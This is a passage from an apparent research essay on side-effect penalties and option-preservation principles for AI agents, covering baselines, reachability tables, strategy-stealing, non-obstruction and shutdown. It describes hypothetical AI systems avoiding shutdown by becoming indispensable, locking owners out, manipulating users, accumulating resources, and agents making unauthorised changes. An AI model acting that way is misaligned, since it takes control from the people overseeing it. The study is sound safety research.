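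The default outcome can also be bad even when the agent did nothing to cause it. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so a stepwise penalty, which compares the outcome with that crash, would not count spilling coffee in the car as a loss. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer as a baseline if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone who knows about driving has to specify it.

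Krakovna at first favoured the stepwise baseline because of the earlier experiments, but the door example persuaded her that some offsetting is desirable, and the paper on future tasks recommends a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. To stop the agent from undoing its own task, she proposes rewarding it in every state where the task is complete, for instance with one point for each step on which the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks also have no definite end, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

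They conclude that the field needs a new baseline and suggest basing it on a causal diagram of the task. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This would distinguish the open door, which is only a means to the shopping, from the intact vase on the floor, which is the point of the rescue. It would also help with the cancer cure if the diagram included what the survivors later do. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period, which gives it a reason to close doors but not to reverse old changes. Krakovna has also proposed restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. She told AXRP that this seemed ad hoc and that there may be no elegant answer.

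### How the baseline moves over time

The third test of stability is whether reapplying a rule changes what it requires. Suppose nothing further changes overnight at the landowner's site unless the owner acts. The table lists the uses each baseline protects on Tuesday, where A is housing, B a school, C the orchard, D a clinic and E a workshop.

| Monday's action | Protected on Tuesday, stepwise | Protected on Tuesday, inaction from the start |
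|---|---|---|
| WAIT | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| DISCARD | A, B | A, B, C |
| SWAP | A, B, D, E | A, B, C |
| ADD | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |

After ADD, the stepwise baseline includes the clinic. Selling the extra land on Tuesday would now incur a penalty of 0.2, even though it would leave the owner with the same uses as WAIT, which incurs no penalty. An owner who looks ahead might decline ADD for that reason. If an owner has other reasons to buy land, the rule discourages them from ever selling what they buy.

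The stepwise baseline also stops counting a loss once it has been penalized. SWAP incurs a single penalty of 0.2, and from Tuesday the orchard no longer counts. If another orchard happens to come up for sale later, the inaction baseline gives the owner a reason to buy it, but the stepwise baseline does not. An owner might give up the orchard this year, the school next year and the housing the year after, each time for something that seemed worth it. The total penalty would be 0.6, the same as for giving up all three at once, but in the fourth year the rule would protect none of the three uses it was supposed to preserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to their concerns.

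Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Vika's post, argued that the stepwise penalty also makes an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would accept a penalty now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot is heading for a blue button and is penalized for any increase or decrease in its ability to reach a red one. Walking straight to the blue button takes it nearer to the red one and then away again, so it is penalized for both changes. If it could easily block itself from moving towards the red button for a few turns, it would incur one penalty and then walk to the blue button without further penalty. It would reduce its total penalty by giving up an option it never intended to use.

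A robot can exploit a loss-only penalty in a similar way. Suppose its job takes it back and forth between a gate with a bell it can ring and a shed ten steps away. Ringing the bell is one step away at the gate, with a reachability of 0.990, and eleven steps away at the shed, with a reachability of 0.895. Each trip to the shed adds 0.095 to the penalty for this outcome, and coming back subtracts nothing. Eleven trips add 1.04, while disabling the bell at the start adds 0.99 once. A robot with eleven trips ahead of it would therefore incur a smaller penalty by destroying the option that the penalty is intended to preserve.

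Armstrong traced the inconsistency to these measures' dependence on the best the agent could do, rather than to the resetting of the baseline, and showed that it also affects the other baselines when the penalty counts gains as well as losses. However, the trick doesn't help the robot when the penalty counts only losses and the baseline is inaction from the start. Disabling the bell then reduces what the robot can reach without changing the baseline, so it can only raise the penalty.

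Of the three baselines, therefore, only inaction from the start distinguishes the preservation principle from the expansion principle and also stays the same over time. However, it may eventually describe a world that nobody has any reason to care about.

### Responsibility for what one causes

Krakovna and colleagues give one possible reason to care about the inaction baseline, which is that an agent is not responsible for what would have happened without it. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether a measure should distinguish between a default in which things go well and one in which a pedestrian dies. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen.

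Basing the preservation principle on responsibility gives the principle the right limits. An owner who fells the orchard is responsible for its loss, but an owner who does nothing is not responsible in the same way for the absence of a clinic. Responsibility also explains why the agent should close the door it opened, since the wind could not have got in if the door had stayed shut. The stepwise baseline looks much less plausible on this view, because people are still responsible for a door they left open after they have walked through it.

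But the argument suits a bystander better than someone with a job. Suppose the orchard will die unless someone waters it, and the owner has hired a caretaker. If the caretaker does nothing, only housing and the school remain, so the inaction baseline excludes the orchard and letting it die counts as no loss. Most people would hold the caretaker responsible, because the owner was relying on them and would otherwise have hired someone else. The driver of a moving car is in a similar position. Judging the responsibility of agents with duties seems to require a baseline in which they do their jobs adequately, and someone has to describe what that involves.

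The inaction baseline also counts effects for which an agent would not normally be held responsible. A doctor who saves a patient is not normally to blame for the trees the patient later fells, because that was the patient's decision. The baseline counts the felled trees as a loss the doctor caused. Excluding them would require separating the agent's own effects from those of other people's choices, and a comparison between two states does not contain that information.

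### The present state as evidence

Another argument is that environments are generally already optimised for humans, an observation Lindner and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2019). Somebody put the vase on the table, probably because they wanted it there. An agent that knows little about human preferences can therefore learn something about them from how people have arranged things, and a large change to that arrangement is more likely to be bad than good.

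In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop this in a way that favours inaction over the starting state. Their baseline is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and they give three reasons why this course of events carries information about what people want. First, past human activity has improved the present state. Second, continued human activity will tend to move it towards states people like better. Third, human preferences evolved to fit the world, which is why people want the oxygen that air contains. The second reason is the important one here. If the customer's decision to eat the sushi is evidence about what people want, an agent should not keep the dish where it started.

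The argument also gives a way to measure how bad a loss is. The other reference point, *orthogonal value*, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of matter. A broken vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophe takes it a large part of the way down to orthogonal value, undoing much of what people have achieved.

This seems a good reason to avoid careless disruption, but it supports preserving the way things are rather than the set of options. The orchard exists, so somebody presumably wanted it. Housing and a school are only possibilities, and that nobody has ruled them out is much weaker evidence that anyone wants to keep them available. The argument also barely applies to ADD, which leaves the orchard alone. There may be no clinic because people do not want one, or because they could not afford one until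 now. And if an agent can infer people's preferences from their surroundings, it can use the same inference to decide what to build, so the argument supports restraint only while the inference is poor.

### Harming and failing to benefit

The most direct defence of a loss-only penalty is that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. Felling the orchard takes something from the people who use it, whereas declining to build a clinic leaves them as they were. Anyone who accepts this distinction has a reason to preserve options that is not also a reason to add them, so this defence passes the first test of stability more clearly than anything in the economic theory of waiting.

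The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen raise a difficulty for this distinction with what they call the paralysis argument. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that everyday actions have indirect effects, both good and bad, that continue indefinitely. We have no reason to believe that these effects do more good than harm. If harms count for more than equal benefits, almost anything a person does seems worse than doing nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen consider several replies and conclude that they all fail.

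A loss-only penalty is an extreme case of this structure, because it gives benefits no weight. Suppose that driving to the shops changes the reachability of 1,000 later outcomes by 0.1 each, half of them up and half down. The net change is zero, but the losses add up to 50. Lindner and colleagues describe the same effect in artificial agents. In an environment sensitive to small disturbances, every ordinary action incurs a large penalty, so a penalty strong enough to prevent real damage also stops the agent from acting. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences.

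They suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular courses of events. If nobody can tell in advance which outcomes a trip to the shops will make easier and which harder, the average reachability of each stays the same and the penalty is zero. This seems the right reply for effects that nobody can foresee, and it fits how people usually judge one another. It helps less with an agent that can foresee far more than people can. Such an agent would still foresee losses from nearly everything it might do, and would need some way to tell which ones matter.

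### Permission as a baseline for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, has mostly moved away from comparing states, though some of it returns to reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a safeguard called POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the two-way penalty from *Conservative Agency*. It allows any scoring function in place of attainable value and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works.

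*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closer to measuring options. It covers 365 tasks in which users falsely accuse an agent of making a mistake. The researchers measure harm by replaying a fixed list of later events on the state the agent leaves behind and calculating the share that fail. This resembles the reward for future tasks, but uses a short list instead of every possible state. The choice of baseline causes little trouble here, because the work was correct before the accusation and the agent could safely have left it alone.

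*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline state with a list of permissions. Each of its 201 tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change the agent made and flags any that are not on the list. For example, a user may ask the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent may also comment on a linked internal ticket. The extra comment removes hardly any options, so a loss-only penalty would be close to zero, but it counts as a violation. Deleting something at the user's request is not a violation, even though it closes options.

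Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked for clarification, and 8.4% otherwise. Newer models have since been released, and their rates may differ.

Permission clearly gets its authority from the user, and permission to do one thing does not imply permission to do more. Using it as the baseline also avoids bad defaults, because nobody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But someone still has to decide which changes are permitted. The benchmark allows a few bookkeeping changes that the user did not mention, similar to closing the door on the way to the shop. Three annotators who had not helped to write the benchmark reached a clear majority on 78 changes and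 agreed with its verdict on 72 of them. They reached no clear majority on some others. Counting only changes visible outside the user's own workspace lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%.

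## Guarding options against chance, decay and rivals

A loss-only penalty gives the landowner no credit for a clinic or a workshop on the neighbouring plot, but it may still give the owner a reason to buy that land. If a fire there could spread to the orchard, for example, the owner might buy a strip of the plot as a firebreak, purely to protect the existing orchard. Whether the penalty rewards this purchase depends first on how it handles chance.

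### An orchard that might burn

Suppose the orchard survives the summer with probability 0.9 if the owner does nothing. A firebreak raises this to some higher probability $p$, but only if the owner cuts it today. The baseline is inaction from the start, and there is no discounting.

One way to calculate the loss is to compare the orchard's average reachability, which is 0.9 in the baseline and $p$ with the firebreak. The penalty is then $\max(0.9-p,\,0)$. This is zero at $p=0.9$, so guarding the orchard to raise $p$ further doesn't reduce the penalty.

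Another way is to compare outcomes. Imagine one summer at the real site and a separate summer at a site where the owner did nothing, and count a loss of 1 whenever the real orchard burns and the imaginary one survives. The expected penalty is

$$0.9\,(1-p),$$

which is 0.09 at $p=0.9$, 0.045 at $p=0.95$ and 0 at $p=1$. Guarding now pays all the way to certainty. Even an owner who does nothing has an expected penalty of 0.09, just for sometimes having worse luck than the imaginary owner.

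Separate draws may look like an odd choice, but Krakovna and colleagues use them in the general formula for their modified future-task reward, the one that pays only when a reference agent has also reached the goal:

$$\sum_{n}\mathbb{P}\big(N_i(s)=n\big)\sum_{n'}\mathbb{P}\big(N_i(s')=n'\big)\,\gamma^{\max(n,n')}.$$

Multiplying the two probabilities treats the agent's luck and the reference agent's luck as independent. Without discounting, the reward for the orchard is $0.9p$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of reaching it. This comes to 0.81 if the agent does nothing and 0.9 if it removes the risk altogether. The difference is an incentive to interfere under the paper's definition, and the paper's proof rules out such incentives only for deterministic environments.

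The table adds the comparison they prefer, in which the real orchard and the imaginary one go through the same summer. It assumes that the firebreak never causes a fire. The last row describes an owner who removes the fire risk and then cuts down the orchard one time in ten.

| What the owner does | Chance the orchard survives | Penalty, averages | Penalty, separate draws | Penalty, same draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
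| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Halves the fire risk | 0.95 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Removes the fire risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes it, then sometimes fells the orchard | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Only the last column gives the verdicts that Krakovna and colleagues want. Using averages lets the owner replace the fire risk with a risk they create themselves, without penalty. Separate draws give that owner the same score as one who did nothing, and they reward anyone who guards against the fire.

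Outside a simulation, though, nobody can rerun the summer. Records from many orchards could show that 90% survive without a firebreak and 95% with one, but not how often an orchard with a firebreak burned when it would have survived without one. With these figures, the same-draw loss could be anything from 0, if firebreaks never cause an orchard to burn, to 0.05, if sparks from the crew's own machinery start every remaining fire. Comparing averages amounts to assuming that this loss is 0. The owner's action may also change the random events themselves. Cutting a firebreak changes who walks past the orchard and when, so it may be unclear what "the same summer" would mean.

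A designer without a simulator therefore has to accept one fault or the other. Averages are probably the safer choice for a capable agent. They reward some guarding, but only up to the baseline. If the owner's building work lowers the orchard's chance of survival to 0.8, a firebreak that restores it to 0.9 removes the penalty, but raising it further brings no extra reward.

Decay makes the choice of baseline matter more. An orchard with a 0.9 chance of surviving each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If the baseline is inaction, the standard falls with the orchard's chance of survival. If the baseline is the starting state, when the orchard certainly existed, the expected loss after ten years is 0.65, even when comparing averages. Under this baseline, the reason to guard the orchard grows with the length of time the rule covers.

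### A goal that is never quite secure

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal may gather resources indefinitely. Suppose an AI has to make a million paperclips and appears to have done so. Its perceptual evidence of success is uncertain, and a sensible agent that reasons by probabilities never assigns zero probability to having failed. It should therefore make more paperclips in case it has miscounted. It might also build an enormous computer to search for obscure ways it could have failed. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*.

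An agent with a limited goal can always become a little more confident that it has met that goal. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, expected value is the probability of success, so anything that raises that probability even slightly is worth doing unless something else in the objective counts against it.

The same reasoning applies to the orchard under separate draws, where the penalty reaches zero only at $p=1$. The owner would plant spare trees in case the first ones die, and hire surveyors to check that the trees are still alive. None of this makes a new use reachable, but an observer would find it hard to distinguish from expansion.

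Comparing averages blocks the argument only if the agent is sure of the averages. Suppose the owner has done some building work and now thinks the orchard's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. The best estimate is 0.9, which matches the baseline. But if the penalty depends on the true chance, its expected value is $\tfrac12\times0.05=0.025$, so a firebreak that adds 0.05 in either case is worth having, though some smaller doubt will remain. An owner who has done nothing doesn't have this problem, because the true chance, whatever it is, is the same in the baseline. So uncertainty about the averages gives an agent a reason to build in a safety margin only once it has begun to act.

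### Costs, thresholds and limits on effort

Guarding options takes effort. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help with many aims but can still be a poor thing to aim for, because the attempt takes time and might fail. Gallow finds a bias towards leaving less to chance but no accompanying bias towards acquiring resources, so a wish for security need not lead to acquisition.

The orchard example gives some idea of how far deducting points for each protective measure would restrain the owner. Suppose losing the orchard deducts 100 points, the owner's penalty uses separate draws, and each further measure halves the remaining fire risk. The first measure saves 4.5 points, the second 2.25, the third about 1.1 and the fourth about 0.6. If each measure deducts 1 point, the owner stops after three, with a fire risk of 1.25%. If each deducts 0.01 points, the owner stops after nine. If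 the deduction starts at 1 point and falls by more than half with each further measure, the owner never stops.

Some people expect the costs of acquiring resources to be much lower for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that this already assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something an agent does not want. That seems right if we know nothing about the agent's desires. But designers who have written the objective know which costs it includes, and these may be few. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and so has no time to hoard resources. Once it has delivered the milk, however, its only remaining reason to act is to make sure that it did. A fixed deadline would help, because nothing the agent did afterwards could affect whether it had met the deadline. A deadline would be harder to attach to the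 preservation principle, which is meant to keep options available for people who don't yet know when they will need them.

The preservation principle has one safeguard that the paperclip goal lacks, because it covers every option. Turning a large part of the planet into computers to watch over the orchard would put housing, the school and nearly everything else out of reach, and the penalty would count all of those losses. An agent would still have reason to guard options in ways that close off nothing else on the list, which may well include acquiring money, information and influence over other people.

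A second reply is to set a threshold for "safe enough". Specifying an output range, such as between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips, doesn't help, because the agent can still doubt whether it has reached the range. Specifying a probability would let an agent that needs to be only 95% sure stop once it is, but IEET reports Bostrom's answer that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way people would find natural.

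This answer is weaker against the preservation principle when one compares averages. The threshold is then the chance that inaction would have left, and an agent that has not yet acted can meet it by doing nothing. The difficulty returns once the agent's task has lowered the orchard's chances and the agent has to restore them, because a threshold only separates adequate from inadequate plans and does not favour a modest firebreak over buying the whole valley. A threshold that does not move with the baseline also becomes harder to meet over longer periods. To have a 0.9 chance of surviving ten years, the orchard can face an annual risk of about 1%, but for a hundred years the risk must be about 0.1%.

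One can also limit the agent's effort directly. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that long-term investment in infrastructure is less worthwhile for an agent with a short time horizon or goals that take few resources to fulfil. Readers suggested capping the energy the agent uses, the matter it moves, its computing time or the area it may touch. Such caps would rule out the most extravagant forms of guarding, but one reader pointed out that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still expected constraint to be extremely difficult. Caps also don't remove the agent's incentive to guard its options, so it would still have a reason to evade them if that gave it more security.

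Another reader proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without in any way preventing the world from going on as usual. This limits a paperclip goal with something very like the preservation principle. It works only if the agent treats "going on as usual" as a constraint on its own conduct. If the agent treats it as a result it must ensure, it will want to guard the world's usual course against everyone else.

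Krakovna and colleagues also mention *quantilization*, a possible method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its available actions instead of taking the best one. If most of those actions are ordinary precautions, it will usually take one. Krakovna and colleagues object that the agent would still sometimes pick a harmful action, so the method does not consistently remove the incentive for side effects.

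### Copying a rival's strategy

Unlike fires, rivals may react to whatever the owner does, and they can also grow. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) describes one way to keep up with rivals that are *unaligned* AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals people do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*.

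Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence. If the copying works, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. An AI system with a definite goal can gather whatever suits that goal, while people who are still working out what they want need flexible influence, meaning influence that would serve many goals. Flexible influence is therefore close to power as Turner and colleagues define it.

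This plan keeps options open by acquiring things. In the comments under the post, Christiano gives "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an instruction a user might give an AI system. The user might not be able to tell which resources will help in the long run, but would still want the system to accumulate them. So under this plan, people who want only to avoid losing control of the future to AI systems would have their own AI systems gather much the same resources.

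Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the post's comments, doubts that people could copy strategies well enough. Dai sees a tension between staying competitive and *corrigibility*, here meaning respect for the user's own short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. Users make mistakes, and a system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans ruthlessly for a goal. People may also be unable to copy a complex strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replies that he means the preferences users would have on reflection, and that the deployed system would learn how to value resources from an even smarter AI. Dai had complained that "short-term preferences" seemed to mean something narrow when Christiano was arguing for safety and something much broader when he was arguing for competitiveness. The complaint has some force here, because a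 narrow instruction to fix a bug gives a system little reason to acquire anything, while a broad instruction to gather influence has it follow the expansion principle on a human's behalf.

Christiano and Dai also disagree about how much people could lose by caring less than AI systems do about the distant future. Christiano thinks this may give unaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answers that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also worries that people may hand resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. He worries about this more than about people opting out of competition, which would also leave such systems with a larger share.

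Dai also notes that the phrase can cover two claims: that people can capture a similar amount of influence, and that doing so would lead to an acceptable outcome. The second is harder to defend, partly because some strategies are not worth copying. A neighbour with 1% of the land can burn down the orchard, and burning something in return would not bring it back. The owner needs guards to prevent the fire, and they may cost far more than starting one.

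### An ability or a share

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* defines power as roughly flexible influence over the future and starts with humanity holding 100% of it. The danger is that AI systems come to hold roughly 100% instead. According to the essay, humanity would have to make a mistake to lose its power, assuming it does not want to give it up. But humanity's share can also fall without anyone giving anything up.

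Suppose people hold 99 units of influence and a rival holds 1. If the rival's influence grows by 10% a year and people's stays constant, the rival will have about 117 units after fifty years. People will still have their 99 units, but their share will have fallen from 99% to 46%. To keep their share, they would have had to increase their influence by 10% a year as well.

Whether this counts as a loss of options depends on the option. If 99 units are enough to build a school and nobody objects to it, people can still build it after fifty years. But if they must outbid or outvote the rival to build it, their chances have declined. In a simple model where the probability of winning equals one's share of the total, the school's reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.46. The table shows when a rule against losses would require people to grow, assuming the rival grows regardless of what they do.

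| What people want to preserve | Measured from today | Measured from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| An ability nobody contests | No growth needed | No growth needed |
| An ability that depends on beating the rival | Grow as fast as the rival | No growth needed |
| A share of all influence | Grow as fast as the rival | No growth needed |

The preservation principle therefore becomes nearly the same as the expansion principle when it protects today's share, or any ability that depends on that share. Comparing outcomes with what would happen under inaction prevents this only because being overtaken is then the default. An AI system that follows such a rule has no reason to join a race for influence, and its designers probably want it to stay out. The same rule would be nearly useless to people who fear being overtaken by AI systems, because the outcome they fear wouldn't count as a loss.

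Protecting a share can also lead to growth that nobody wanted. Suppose two AI developers, or two states, each hold 100 units and want only to avoid falling behind. Neither can see exactly what the other has, so each year both aim for 10% more than the other had the year before. After ten years each has about 259 units, but each still holds half the total. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, because what one side does for its own safety makes the other less safe.

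Holding a rival back protects a share just as effectively as growing does. In the fifty-year example, people would keep their 99% without acquiring anything if they could stop the rival from growing. Dai mentions two alternatives in case copying fails: gaining a large enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned systems from arising, or getting the world's governments to coordinate on preventing them. The first would take far more power than matching the rival. The second might take much less, because both sides keep their shares if neither grows. However, each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

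## Whose options are kept

A company that guards its share of influence against a rival is protecting its own options, whereas an AI system that works for people should protect those people's options. However, relative reachability and the two-way penalty from *Conservative Agency* both compute what the agent itself could still achieve, which their designers use as a stand-in for what people could achieve.

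### What the agent can reach and what people can reach

An agent's options are an exact stand-in for people's options if the agent is perfectly obedient and never breaks down, because people need only ask to get anything it can bring about. The stand-in also works for damage that nobody can repair, such as cutting down an orchard, because the agent and the owner lose the same options.

An agent and its owner can lose different options when the agent might refuse a request. Suppose the landowner employs an AI manager, and either of them could still turn the site into housing (A), a school (B) or an orchard (C). In the table, the manager will not open a locked gate when the owner asks. As before, each loss is a share of all five uses, including the clinic and workshop that neither can reach.

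| What the manager does | Manager's options | Owner's options | Manager's loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fells the orchard | A, B | A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Locks the gate and keeps the only key | A, B, C | None | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hands over the key and shuts down | None | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 |

If a manager is penalized only for losing its own options, it can lock the owner out without penalty and has a reason not to hand over the key. Heitzig and Potham therefore want to measure what people are able to do, rather than what the manager can do.

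Measuring people's options also requires knowing what the AI will do and what people can manage in practice. A locked gate is no obstacle if the manager opens it on request, and people may achieve much less than the best possible policy would.

### An AI that values its own options

Some people have recently argued that advanced AI will preserve options without being told to. A system that expects to exist for a long time cannot predict which resources, abilities or even goals will matter to it later, so it should be reluctant to close off futures. It should also be reluctant to coerce others, because coercion closes off their futures. And it should let people flourish, because they produce ideas and ways of life that it could not come up with alone. If so, designers might not need to specify human values at all.

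The uncertainty in this argument is about the AI's own needs, so the argument covers the AI's own options. People matter only as a source of novelty, and their protection lapses if they start closing off futures faster than they open them. Presumably the AI would judge when that had happened. The AI could also benefit from people's ideas without leaving them in charge. It could keep them comfortable, read everything they wrote and make all the important decisions itself, and it would lose nothing by doing so.

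The familiar argument that AI systems will seek power because it helps with many goals has a similar starting point. Thorstad reports that its defenders also say aligned systems are hard to build, because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Both arguments could be right about the AI's options, since an AI might avoid irreversible acts, including killing everyone, and still take control because control keeps the most futures open to it.

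### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Alex Turner proposed a test that starts from people's options. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals $S$ if switching it on does not lower people's attainable value for any goal in the set, compared with leaving it off:

$$V_P(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_P(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S.$$

Here $V_P$ is how well people would do if they pursued $P$ with their actual abilities, given how the AI would actually behave.

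In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If the person switches it on, the AI chooses donuts, dogs or pancakes, and each choice obstructs some goal. Donuts obstruct anyone who prefers dogs, and vice versa, while pancakes obstruct both groups. An AI that doesn't know the person's goal can avoid this only by leaving some of the choice to the person, whose actions depend on the goal.

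Non-obstruction applies the preservation principle to people. For each goal considered separately, people must be able to do at least as well if the AI is turned on as they could if it stayed off, but they need not do better. An AI that hid somewhere, gave back the little energy it had used and did nothing else would meet this condition. Turner treats *empowering* people as a stronger condition, in which the AI raises the value people can attain for many goals, for instance by giving them a lot of money and then shutting itself off.

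Turner set out to explain why people want AI systems that they can correct and that do not manipulate them. People who can correct an AI can still get what they want if its designers have made a mistake. On this view, correction is a means to non-obstruction, and an AI that reliably empowered people would be acceptable even if nobody could correct it.

The baseline is what would happen if this AI were left off. If somebody would then switch on another AI that destroys the world, this AI could kill everyone and still count as obstructing nobody. Turner agreed that this would be a silly baseline to use.

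### Protecting a narrow default

Joe Collman objected that a rule allowing only improvements that don't reduce attainable value for any goal is not what people want. Suppose one policy changes attainable value across a list of goals by (+1, 0, ..., 0) and another by (−1, +10, ..., +10). Non-obstruction permits the first and forbids the second. With ten equally likely goals, the first policy gains 0.1 on average and the second gains 8.9, so someone who did not know which goal was theirs would surely want the second.

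The rule does more harm if people would make a serious mistake without the AI. Collman imagines them hastily building a paradise for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Attainable value for that one goal is then very high with the AI off, and a non-obstructive AI has to match it. The AI therefore cannot warn people if the warning would make them change course. It might even have to lock in the outcome while they are still heading for it, because it foresees that they would later want something else.

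Turner replied that the baseline is how well people would do at each goal if they tried for it, not the single outcome they would end up with, and that people can usually find reasonable ways to pursue quite different goals. Collman answered that people can pursue one goal and achieve another. For example, if somebody released a powerful system too early, people might end up in the same hairstyle paradise whichever of many goals they had been pursuing.

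Turner also said that non-obstruction was meant to explain the benefits of correctable AI, not to serve as a constraint on an AI's optimisation. That seems a fair defence of the concept, but the objection still applies to using it as a rule.

Collman considered but abandoned a baseline in which people know everything the AI knows. The rule protects real people less when the imagined people are more competent. The AI could leave humanity in a position where a small mistake would lead to disaster and still count as non-obstructive, because the imagined people would never make that mistake.

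The two agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve 98% of attainable value for each goal. In another of Collman's examples, people cannot yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan serves Q well but P only 40% as well. The AI has found a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. The strict rule forbids the AI to mention this plan if people would then adopt it, but the margin allows it. The margin also leaves time for long reflection, since even a few thousand years of thought would probably reduce attainable value by less than 2%.

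Whether the margin permits the policy with (−1, +10, ..., +10) depends on the first goal's starting value. A loss of 1 is within the margin if that value was 100, but not if it was 10. Losses within the margin can also compound. If people compare each new version of an AI with the world just before its release, and each version lowers attainable value by the full 2%, attainable value falls to 49% of its original level after 35 versions.

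### An AI that people cannot afford to switch off

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise non-obstruction for the decision to shut an AI down. The AI first acts, which may influence the person. The person then either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI either complies or does not. They define three properties:

- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever the person asks it to, along with any other agents it has created.
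- *Vigilance*: the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping the AI would be better than letting it continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down would leave the person, on average, at or above a fixed neutral level.

They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact. This largely supports Turner's link between correction and non-obstruction. An AI that shuts down when that would be best for the person can still be obstructive. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants and does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down at the right times, but if the user simply wanted to be obeyed, they would be better off with it shut down.

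An AI can be non-obstructive in this sense without being cautious, so it can avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. Suppose people's situation is worth 0 before an AI takes over the electricity network and runs it badly. Letting the AI continue is then worth −50, and stopping it is worth −100. A vigilant person lets it continue, and the AI counts as non-obstructive because −50 is better than −100.

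The loophole exists because Carey and Everitt compare continuing with shutting down only after the AI has taken its first actions, so the damage is already part of the baseline. Turner's comparison with never switching the AI on would count the damage. Caution also counts it, because it uses a fixed level. Carey and Everitt suggest that existing penalties for side effects could help make an AI cautious without full knowledge of what people value. They also note that guaranteeing vigilance is a very strict requirement.

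### Expanding what people can do

A non-obstructive AI may do nothing, so researchers who want a helpful assistant have tried expanding people's options instead. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning the person's control over future states, without guessing the person's goal. If heavy objects block a hallway, such an assistant clears a path rather than carrying the person to wherever it thinks they want to go.

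The test used a grid world where blocks trap a simulated person trying to reach a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The table gives success rates over 100 random goals and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
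| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Guesses among all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on the goal square. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment avoided this but took more steps. Measuring how varied the person's possible future states are takes less computation than measuring empowerment, and in a user study it also helped real people land a simulated spacecraft.

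Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the approach to a cooperative cooking game. Their assistant increases the influence people have given how they actually behave, rather than the most influence they could have. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, this influence sets a lower bound on people's average reward across goals. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all states and that people can reach every state given enough time. If people can always reach every state, no loss is permanent, so the theorem offers little reassurance about irreversible losses.

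Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power more directly, by how well a person could attain each of many possible goals. They give person $h$ the score

$$X_h=\sum_g v_h(g)^2,$$

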